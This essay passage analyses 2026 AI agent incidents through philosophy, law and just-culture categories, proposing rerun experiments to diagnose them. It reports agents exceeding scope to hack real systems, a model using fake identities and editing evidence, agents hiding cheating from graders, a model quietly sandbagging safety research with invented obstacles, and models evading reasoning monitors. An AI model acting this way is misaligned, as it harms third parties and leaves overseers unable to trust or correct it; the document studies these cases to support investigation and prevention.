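Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind. It has to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside trigger, and adapt the rules by which it changes. If it can also cause moral good or evil, it is accountable for what it does, meaning that people can properly identify it as the source of the act and correct it. That does not make it responsible, because praise and blame require intentions and other mental states. Their example was a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life. The dog plays a leading part in a moral event but treats the rescue as a game. For artificial agents that do harm, they proposed measures such as modification, disconnection and deletion.

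Ferguson could accept nearly all of this. Manufacturers already recall and modify cars with faulty brakes, and they can justify doing so without calling the car a moral agent. Accountability in this sense helps an investigator find the proximate cause, but it gives no reason to ask whether that cause was reckless.

The philosopher Christian List set a higher standard in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He started from corporations and states, which people already hold responsible even though they have no brains of their own. List argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, has or could get with reasonable effort the information it needs to assess its options, and has enough control to choose between them. None of these conditions requires a biological body, and List saw no reason in principle why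 an artificial system could not meet them, though he did not claim that the systems of the time did.

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how close current AI agents come to meeting the conditions for fault. A hammer meets none of them, and a tiger cannot know that there is a rule against biting. But Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real internet would be wrong, and at least one agent in the Hugging Face attack judged another's conduct malicious. These systems can state a rule and apply it to a case, but whether the rule guides them is a separate question. Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier confidence in what a model's statements reveal about its beliefs.

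Control is harder to assess. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in the original run but usually carried on in the reruns. A person who does the right thing one time in several is in one sense able to do it, but an investigator would hesitate to find them at fault on that alone.

Responding to reasons is the one condition for fault with experimental evidence, because investigators can change the reasons and watch what happens. In Anthropic's reruns, altered evidence restrained Opus 4.7 much more readily than Mythos 5, although the investigators varied different facts for the two models. People also differ in how responsive they are to reasons, which is why criminal law treats young children differently from adults. The evidence therefore supports, at most, a claim about what a particular model responds to in a particular setting, not a general verdict on whether AI meets the conditions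 for fault.

### Legal duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose a broad set of duties on AI agents without first settling the philosophy. The law would also require developers to design agents that comply. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They are mainly concerned with the highly capable agents that companies hope to build, which could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They worry most about such agents in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from being sued, and where an agent that obeyed every order would remove a check that reluctant employees now provide.

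Under older proposals of this sort, programmers would have translated statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary because current models can read laws and reason about them with some reliability.

A remaining legal obstacle is that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that saying AIs should follow the law is at present like saying cows should. He describes two ways around this. Under a "fictive" approach, saying that an agent broke the law means that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Under the "actual" approach, which he prefers, the law makes the agent a "legal actor" that has duties but need not have rights.

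Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave senators an example of the fictive approach at the September 30 hearing. Johnson reports that Ohm suggested taking any of the long accounts of what happened at OpenAI and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. The exercise is effective because it focuses attention on the conduct rather than the novelty of an AI agent. But it also implies an employee who knew what he was doing, and whether anyone or anything at OpenAI had that knowledge is the question in dispute.

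O'Keefe objects to the fictive approach because agents increasingly do things no human could do. They may copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, erase their own memories, or deal with hundreds of people at once. A jury would then have to decide whether an imaginary human with these abilities had broken the law. The Hugging Face attack already raises this difficulty because about 700 agents took part. Before asking whether "the agent" knew that the access was unauthorized, an investigator must decide whether to count one actor, 700, or one for each underlying model. O'Keefe thinks courts will need a doctrine on when to treat copies of a model as the same actor, and that they will not be able to derive it from comparison with humans.

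The actual approach would also help people who want to hold companies liable. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong. An agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so giving it duties would provide the wrong for which the company could be held liable.

The idea of duties without personhood has some precedent in law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical study of the proposal, identifies a Spanish category of entities without legal personality as an existing analogue. Corporations are a looser precedent because they hold rights as well as duties, and the law controls them through the people who act for them.

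*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a suggested standard under which an AI behaves unreasonably if its rate of causing injury is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same kind of thing. An investigator could apply that standard using a table of accident rates, without considering what the system knew or believing that it deserved blame. This would establish a kind of fault, but one that Marx set aside when he based discipline on awareness of risk.

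The workshop report also gives an argument closer to ordinary blame. If an AI behaved much more culpably than the person who used it, for example by committing a crime to carry out an innocent request, it would be unjust to hold that person fully responsible. This is plausible for a customer who asks an agent to book a flight and learns that it stole a card number. It is much weaker for the developer that trained the agent and chose its safeguards, and the developer benefits most if some of the fault is assigned to the AI.

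### Punishment and the origin of the agent's dispositions

One objection to blaming an AI is that nothing is at stake for it. O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede this in the workshop report. An agent designed only to do what its principal intends would have no conscience and no fear of imprisonment or damage to its reputation. They treat this as a reason to build compliance into the agent beforehand, since later penalties would do little. A court could order a developer to retrain or withdraw a model, but the developer would bear the cost.

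The objection combines two claims. The first is that the prospect of consequences does not change what the system does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face make this doubtful. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a congressional panel that the agents looked for information on how OpenAI was evaluating them because they feared it would detect their cheating. "Feared" may be too strong, but the agents did act differently because detection was possible. The second claim is that nothing can go well or badly for the system. Hiding from a grader does not refute this, since a program can be sensitive to detection without suffering when it is detected. That sensitivity is enough for deterrence, but punishment can be fair only if it can harm whoever is punished.

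Those who think an AI can be at fault may reply that fault does not depend on whether the agent can be punished. A man who cheats his neighbor is at fault even if he dies before anyone can punish him. The reply is sound, but finding an AI at fault would not change what an employer or regulator does. They would modify or withdraw a dangerous model whether or not they thought it culpable.

The other objection is that an AI agent's dispositions come from its developer, who chooses the training data and the rewards, tests the result, and can change it. Philosophers of free will have long discussed similar cases. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagined neuroscientists who engineer a man to reason selfishly, so that he decides to commit a murder. He acts on reasons, yet it seems wrong to blame him. To account for such cases, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility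 and Control* (1998) that an agent is responsible only if the process that produces the action is the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons. Whether the process is the agent's own depends partly on how the agent came to have it.

People do not choose their genes or upbringing either, so the objection risks excusing everybody. The difference is one of degree, because parents cannot specify a child's character or replay its worst behaviour with the evidence altered. The comparison with Pereboom's neuroscientists is also imperfect. They wanted their man to kill, whereas OpenAI did not want its models to attack Hugging Face, and its training produced the dispositions behind the attack unintentionally.

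That weakens the case for treating the agent as a mere instrument, but it does not excuse the developer. A company that makes a product with a dangerous trait is answerable for that trait, whether it designed the trait in or failed to keep it out. Two people who rob a bank can each be fully guilty, and in the same way an agent's fault would not, by itself, reduce the developer's fault or the need to examine the conduct of the people who trained it.

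### The responsibility gap

Some writers fear the opposite outcome, in which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer of a machine is responsible for its defects and the operator for using it improperly. Both kinds of responsibility assume that somebody can predict and control what the machine will do. A machine that learns changes its own behavior after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither party can foresee even in principle. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unfair, and that the machine cannot be blamed in their place. Society must then give up such machines or accept harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

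Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers had warned that the system might choose its own targets. The commander did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. The weapon made the decision, but Sparrow held that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. He argued that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

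In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the responsibility gap exists. He saw responsibility as a set of flexible practices, such as asking someone to explain a decision and holding someone to account for its results. When one practice does not fit, another may. For example, a developer who could not have foreseen a particular act can still explain why the system was running with reduced safeguards, and can pay for the damage. Tigard thought that people could extend some of these practices to machines.

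Tigard is more persuasive than Matthias about the incidents of 2026, mainly because Matthias's premise about prediction does not distinguish a particular act from the general kind of act. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face, but its staff had earlier signs that models were leaving their test environments. Anthropic, too, knew that cybersecurity tests favor models that persist. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, points out that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know its agents could do this. Each published report narrows any responsibility gap that may have existed.

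Part of Sparrow's worry remains. An employee who had broken into a company and spent days hiding his cheating would deserve severe blame, but no person at OpenAI did that. The people involved were at most careless or reckless about containment. Just culture gives a reason not to insist that somebody take the severe blame anyway, because it already denies that a worse outcome must be the fault of a more blameworthy person.

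Ryan and colleagues mention the view, which they attribute to Munch, that a responsibility gap may even be welcome because it spares individuals from unfair blame. They object to leaving responsibility vague, because the human nearest the machine may then be blamed for outputs that person did not create and may not have understood. Their method assigns each task to a named person, organization or system during development, so that investigators can later tell an omission by a test engineer from a decision by a manager who never gave the engineer the tools to prevent it.

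### How the law treats an agent's acts

At present, a court in the United States cannot convict an AI agent of breaking the law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Johnson reports that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. This requirement is close to Marx's question about risk, since both concern a particular person's state of mind.

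Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that corporate criminal liability normally depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that an AI has no such intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent may be acting intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

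Prosecutors could try to rely on recklessness, but they would still face the difficulty that Raj described. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a highly capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the internet, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But in the words they quote, "recklessly" applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

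Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers. The case shows that a defendant can be convicted without having directed each intrusion. But Morris wrote his program to spread, whereas OpenAI put its models behind controls it expected to work. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

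Kash Patel, the FBI director, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit a crime. That would exclude every incident described above. A company could still be prosecuted if someone inside it knew enough. Kajunju argues that after several public incidents, it would be hard to call another one unknowing. That argument is contestable, because knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that one is breaking into a specific system now.

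Civil law depends less on anyone's state of mind, and its remedies are all against companies. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable precautions, and a product liability claim on whether the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Ferguson has suggested that its power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the congressional panel: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". On September 29 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group is seeking an injunction against unauthorized access by the company and its agents, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

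California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, including that they could not have foreseen the harm. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) lists the law among the legal risks for companies that run agents.

Congress may go further. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make people and companies liable, despite the headline. It would apply the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The operator provision, at least as MeriTalk summarizes it, is philosophically odd because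 the recklessness seems to belong to the agent. A court would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, or read the word as describing the operator. The developer provision avoids this problem because it concerns only what the developer knew and did.

Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody would then need to establish what the agent or the company knew or intended.

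### What remains of just culture for an AI

If an AI agent cannot deserve blame, then shielding it from blame does not make its treatment fairer. A manager who declined to punish the phlebotomist spared her an injustice, but punishing a hammer or a tiger would not be an injustice to it.

The position is much the same under the law-following proposal, although that proposal gives agents real duties. An entity with duties but no rights can breach those duties, but it has no claim to fair treatment in response. Fairness toward an agent would matter only if a penalty could wrongly damage its interests, and neither List's conditions for responsibility nor O'Keefe's category of legal actor establishes that it has any. Fairness toward the employees who built and tested the agent still matters just as much.

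The remaining purposes of just culture do not depend on whether the AI system deserves punishment or leniency. Leniency could still help an investigation if a model discloses less when it expects a penalty, and the threat of consequences could still affect a model's conduct if it takes them into account. Whether models behave in these ways is an empirical question. Investigating the surrounding system does not depend even on that, because the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests needed closing whether the model was culpable, mistaken or incapable of fault.

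## Sorting AI behavior into error, risk-taking and knowing violation

Many fixes depend on why the agent acted, though some do not. If it attacked a real company because its prompt described a simulation, correcting the prompt should help. But if it recognized that the company was off limits and attacked anyway, a clearer prompt will probably change little. Investigators could use just culture's three categories to diagnose the failure without asking what the agent deserves.

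### What the categories mean for an AI agent

An AI agent makes an honest error when it acts on a false belief or lacks the skill for the task. OpenAI (2026) describes a likely case, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular, which also provided Anthropic's test environment, told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access and instructed it to break into a fictional target. The target shared its name with a real domain, and a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. The model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. A false belief can be corrected by supplying the missing fact or changing the surroundings that made the belief false. If the agent lacks a skill, the developer can train it further or the deployer can stop giving it that job.

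For an AI agent, the counterpart of at-risk behavior is working around an obstacle when the limit is unclear, which Anthropic calls persistence. One of its models, for example, used link-shortening services to get past the limits on a web-reading tool. The deployer can respond as the hospital did to the phlebotomist, by explaining the limit and removing whatever made the shortcut attractive. An agent has less reason to look for a workaround if it has a permitted way to report that it is stuck.

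An agent commits a knowing violation when it breaches a limit that it had been told of and had registered. A limit counts as registered if there is evidence that it affected the agent's processing, for instance because the agent restated it in its reasoning trace or behaved differently once someone had stated it. Concealment is especially strong evidence of a knowing violation, since an agent has little reason to hide conduct that it treats as permitted. Repeating the rule will not fix the problem, so the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model, and the deployer has to make the act technically impossible in the meantime.

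This last category departs from Marx. He asked whether a person knew of the danger, and he did not call the phlebotomist reckless even though she knew the rule. The two standards can lead to different judgments of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned in tests that an action was out of scope and then went ahead, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Marx would probably coach a person who thought that way. For an AI, knowledge of the limit is the more useful standard, because the deployer can use it to judge whether another written rule is likely to work. The record should still include the agent's stated excuse, since a developer who retrains the model needs to know which excuse to train against.

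### The federal definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on events of this kind, which they call "SI control incidents". They use "SI" because an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance is mainly for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

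According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or keep it under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the effects of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model. In both cases the agent did what somebody told it to do, and investigators need to find out who that was and how they got in, whereas a control incident has no intruder to find. Eurasia Review's *The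 Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look the same.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects to the exclusion, arguing that a company whose systems an agent has damaged needs the same help whether or not the agent was following planted commands. This is a fair complaint about who receives warnings and support. The exclusion is still sensible for diagnosis, provided nobody concludes that an agent deceived by an attacker needs no repair. Such an agent has made something like an honest error about whose orders it is following, and developers can train against that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection rose from 96.23 percent in an earlier model to 99.79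 percent in Astra.

The limits that an agent breaches may be "explicit or implicit". Implicit limits have to count because no operator can write down everything an agent should leave alone. For example, nobody at Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to invent evidence for homicide detectives. If only written rules counted, an operator could also lower its incident count by writing fewer rules. But people often decide what was implicit after the event, when the harm makes the limit look obvious. An operator who never considered a risk can then claim that any sensible agent would have known the limit. The guidance recommends that operators define each agent's scope and security boundary in advance, which reduces this problem.

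An event can qualify under the definition whether the agent made a mistake, took a shortcut or knowingly broke a rule. The agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so an event can still qualify if somebody left a connection open by mistake. The Irregular case is harder to judge because the model was instructed to break into a target with a certain name, and it broke into a site with that name. Whether the break-in was uninstructed depends on whether the instruction covered the name or the simulated machine behind it.

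### Turning the substitution test into an experiment

In Reason's substitution test, colleagues say what they would have done in the same position. With an AI agent, investigators can run the test as an experiment, as Anthropic did after its break-ins. They need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior), the software around it, and logs detailed enough to recreate the situation, all of which the federal guidance recommends preserving.

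Running the same model many times from the same point shows whether the act was typical or rare. Running another model in the same setting comes closest to Reason's test, because it shows whether a comparable agent would have done the same. Repeating the run with the rule stated explicitly shows whether an unclear rule explains the act.

This example and its numbers are invented. A company asks an agent to compile a sales report, but the agent's account cannot open one of the tables. The agent finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to open the table and finish the report. Nobody had told it which accounts it could use. Investigators run the job 100 times in each condition and count the runs in which the agent uses the password. In an added condition, they attach a note saying that the password belongs to a named employee and is not a team login, which corrects a possible false belief.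 The columns show three results they might get.

| Condition (100 invented reruns each) | Unclear limit | Disregarded limit | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, original setting | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Comparable model, original setting | 57 | 8 | 55 |
| Same model, told to use only accounts it is entitled to | 5 | 58 | 60 |
| Same model, told whose password it is | 59 | 61 | 4 |

If the limit was unclear, a comparable model behaves much the same way and stating the rule plainly nearly ends the practice, so the company should write the rule and clear out the folder. If the model disregards the limit, stating the rule makes almost no difference and few other models behave this way, so the company needs to retrain or replace the model.

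Stating the rule has no effect either when the agent mistakenly believes the password is a team login, because it thinks it is already complying. Only correcting that belief changes what it does. An investigator who tested only the rule could mistake this honest error for a violation.

With 100 reruns, a count of 62 is compatible with a true rate of about 52 to 71 percent, so the difference between 62 and 57 could easily be chance. Reruns can also miss rare acts. If the agent never used the password in 100 reruns, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, or about 300 such acts if a company ran the job 10,000 times. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A single rerun is therefore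 nearly worthless as evidence, whether or not the agent repeats the act.

A comparable model is also a less reliable standard than a comparable colleague. Reason specified someone competent and well motivated, and nobody has established that AI models in general are either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught every model it examined trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests at least sometimes. AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or expressly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When two models misbehave in the same way, the cause may be a setting that would mislead any sensible agent, or a fault that their developers trained into both. A similar problem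 arises in human trades when a violation becomes normal practice. Rerunning the task with the rule stated helps to separate the explanations, because a clear rule should restrain an agent that had merely misunderstood.

The federal guidance also recommends that, before restarting an agent, the operator replay the recorded incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. This replay tests the controls but not the agent's disposition.

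### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI compared OpenAI's models in this way before the company released Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI ran through a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

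No real system was at risk, because AISI simulated the results of every tool the models used. It also switched off the cyber classifiers. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. The percentages also reflect ability as well as willingness, since a failed attempt would not count as a completed attack. However, ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models did.

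AISI also ran the test with instructions rewritten to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the behavior fell substantially. Astra still completed some attacks on simulated internet targets. Much of the original conduct therefore looks like at-risk behavior that depended on an unclear limit. The remaining attacks look more like knowing violations, especially as Astra often recognized the scope in its reasoning before exceeding it.

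Astra's requests for permission do not fit either description neatly. It often asked before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A careful employee would also ask first, but acting on a reply that Astra suspected nobody had written is much worse. However, a human supervisor who gave the same reply to a proposed attack on a third party would be accountable for it, and here AISI had supplied the reply.

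In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These findings can all be accurate, because a rate of misconduct describes a model in a particular setting. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. An investigator who wants to know why Astra did something in one company's network has to recreate that network, because neither set of published rates can substitute for testing there.

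### AISI's runs on the live internet

Before the simulations, AISI had an incident of its own, the best-documented one in which an organization other than the developer did the testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had again disabled the classifiers. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

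Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not a clean substitution test, because the runs affected one another and so the agents did not all face the same situation. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI says that Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

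In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior by an agent against a real person without specific instructions.

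AISI's own account of the conditions makes it doubtful that this was a knowing violation. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not set rules for using the open internet or prohibit deceiving people. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed the task had no solution within the intended scope. The misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. In a passage of the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

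The editing of the evidence needs careful interpretation because Mythos 5 was hiding from the person it was trying to deceive, and an agent in a hacking exercise may treat deceiving the target as part of the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were trying to get their cheating past the scorer, which belonged to the organization that had set the task. Concealment from the operator is much better evidence that an agent had registered the operator's disapproval.

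### Sorting the incidents of 2026

The table gives a provisional category for the better-documented events. "Shortcut" stands for at-risk behavior.

| Event | Category | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Honest error | The real site had the fictional target's name, and the model had been told it was offline | It also found and used credentials for the site |
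| Haiku 4.5 submits a government form | Honest error | It apparently expected another confirmation page | It submitted the form several times after an instruction to stop short |
| Research model submits a live form | Honest error or shortcut | The practice copy failed to load or the model closed it | Whether it noticed that the replacement was live |
| Claude gets past tool limits and access tokens | Shortcut | It worked around a restriction to finish its task | How clear each restriction was |
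| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Shortcut | It rarely questioned its authority, but held back more when given clues | In two runs it reasoned that the company was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Shortcut or knowing violation | No rule on using the internet, but sustained deception | Whether it knew the people were real |
| Hugging Face attack | Knowing violation | Agents evaded controls and tried to hide cheating from the scorer | What each of about 700 agents had registered |
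| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | No good fit | It claimed to believe it was in a simulation | The belief seemed to serve the goal |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a homicide tip | No good fit | It did not appear to consider who would read the tip | Whether the general warning covered it |

The categories work fairly well near the top of the table because the evidence there bears on a specific fact, such as the name of a website or the number of confirmation pages. They also help when the instruction alone would be misleading. Haiku 4.5 disobeyed an express order when it submitted the government form. That looks like the clearest breach in the table, but the model may have misjudged which click was final, much as a driver might miss a stop sign hidden by a hedge.

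Mythos 5's malicious package does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. By its own account, the model was acting on a false belief, which would make this an honest error. But Anthropic's reruns suggest that it held on to the belief because the belief let it continue. People do this too, and courts apply the doctrine of willful blindness to defendants who deliberately avoid finding out. None of the three standard repairs is enough for such a model. It can explain away a corrected prompt or conclude that a plainly stated limit does not apply. The developer has to train the biased reasoning out of the model, and until then the operator has to assume that ambiguous warnings will not stop it.

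The homicide tip is hard to classify for the opposite reason, because there seems to have been too little reasoning to sort. Haiku 4.5 faced no obstacle, and Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content. This resembles negligence, which already fit poorly in Marx's scheme. When deciding how to fix the behavior, it makes most sense to treat it as a lack of skill at recognizing when someone will actually read a form, though a developer who called it at-risk behavior would probably write similar training examples.

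A single event can also involve several kinds of conduct. Opus 4.7 made four runs against the same company, and its reasoning about the target varied between them. In the Hugging Face attack, at least one agent saw the same messages as the others and refused to take part. A single label for the event would hide that agent, the one an investigator most wants to understand.

The amount of harm doesn't show which category an act belongs to, as Marx argued about nurses. The Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files in the Medicare statistics portal, but that doesn't establish whether the agent mistook the files for public ones, took a shortcut or ignored a limit. The deletion of the database at PocketOS doesn't establish the category either. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*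 describes an agent that OpenAI had asked to find information about large lakes online. The agent instead got the answer from the programming language Python, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. The damage was trivial and the answer may have been right. The blood that the technologist released under her colleague's forged initials was also right, but in both cases the investigator should worry about the deception.

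### Whether the evidence can support a category

Several of these judgments rest on reasoning traces, which may not show what drove the act. The problem is worse with Astra. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether its models could alter their reasoning on request. For traces of moderate length, Astra did so 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only a series of actions, leaving an investigator no reasoning to read. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

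Investigators can avoid this problem by basing the categories on the agent's behavior across reruns instead of its words. If an agent takes the same forbidden route whether or not the rule is in the prompt, but hides what it did only when the rule is there, then the rule has affected its behavior, whatever the trace contains. This evidence is enough to justify the label "registered" and to choose a repair. It does not establish that the agent knew anything in the way the forging technologist did, but an investigation whose sole purpose is prevention does not need to establish that.

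Concealment is also hard to classify, because training can make it a habit. Inc. Russia reports that Astra quietly did worse work on some AI safety research, completing 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with 16 percent on comparison tasks about capabilities. Astra cited obstacles that did not exist and did not admit that it was declining to help. OpenAI traced this to training that may have accidentally rewarded hidden avoidance of sensitive topics, and found a grading tool that favored covert refusals over open ones. It found no evidence that the model meant to sabotage the research. A person who invents excuses usually knows why, but an investigator has to examine a model's training before concluding the same about it. Correcting the grader and retraining the model is the kind of repair that a knowing violation would call for anyway.

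Critics can also object that small changes in wording alter what these systems do, so a drop in misconduct after somebody states the rule might be due mostly to the new phrasing. Investigators can test this with a control. In the hypothetical password case, they could reword the original instructions in ten ways that keep the meaning the same. A fall to 5 uses of the password after the rule was added would be convincing if the reworded versions produced between 55 and 68 uses, but not if they produced anywhere from 10 to 90. Such wide variation would also show that the deployer cannot rely on written limits, because whether the agent follows them depends on phrasing. The deployer would have to block the act by technical means.

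### Many copies of one disposition

When a hospital finds that a technologist made an honest error, the finding applies only to her, and the hospital can reasonably console her and let her return to work. An AI model, however, runs as many copies with the same weights, so a weakness that appears in one agent is present, at least as a tendency, in every other agent built on that model, including those working for other customers. The federal guidance therefore advises operators to investigate similar agents and pause them while an inquiry continues.

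Copies of a model can behave differently even though they share the same weights. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face episode did not join the attack, probably partly because each agent had seen and done different things, partly by chance, and partly because several models were involved. It therefore makes sense to diagnose how a model behaves in a type of situation. The repair has to be based on a claim such as "this model uses other people's passwords when its own access fails", because "this agent took a shortcut" is a fair description of only one run.

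The responses used for people in each category change as a result. Coaching works on the phlebotomist because she remembers the conversation, but an explanation typed to an agent normally has no effect after that run ends unless somebody adds it to the standing instructions or the training data. Reason's last question, about a history of unsafe acts, also changes meaning, because a new copy has no record of its own but the model's record is relevant to every copy. The label "honest error" is also less reassuring for an AI, since a slip that is tolerable when one tired person makes it once a year will regularly cause accidents when it occurs at the same rate across a million runs.

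### Who applies the labels

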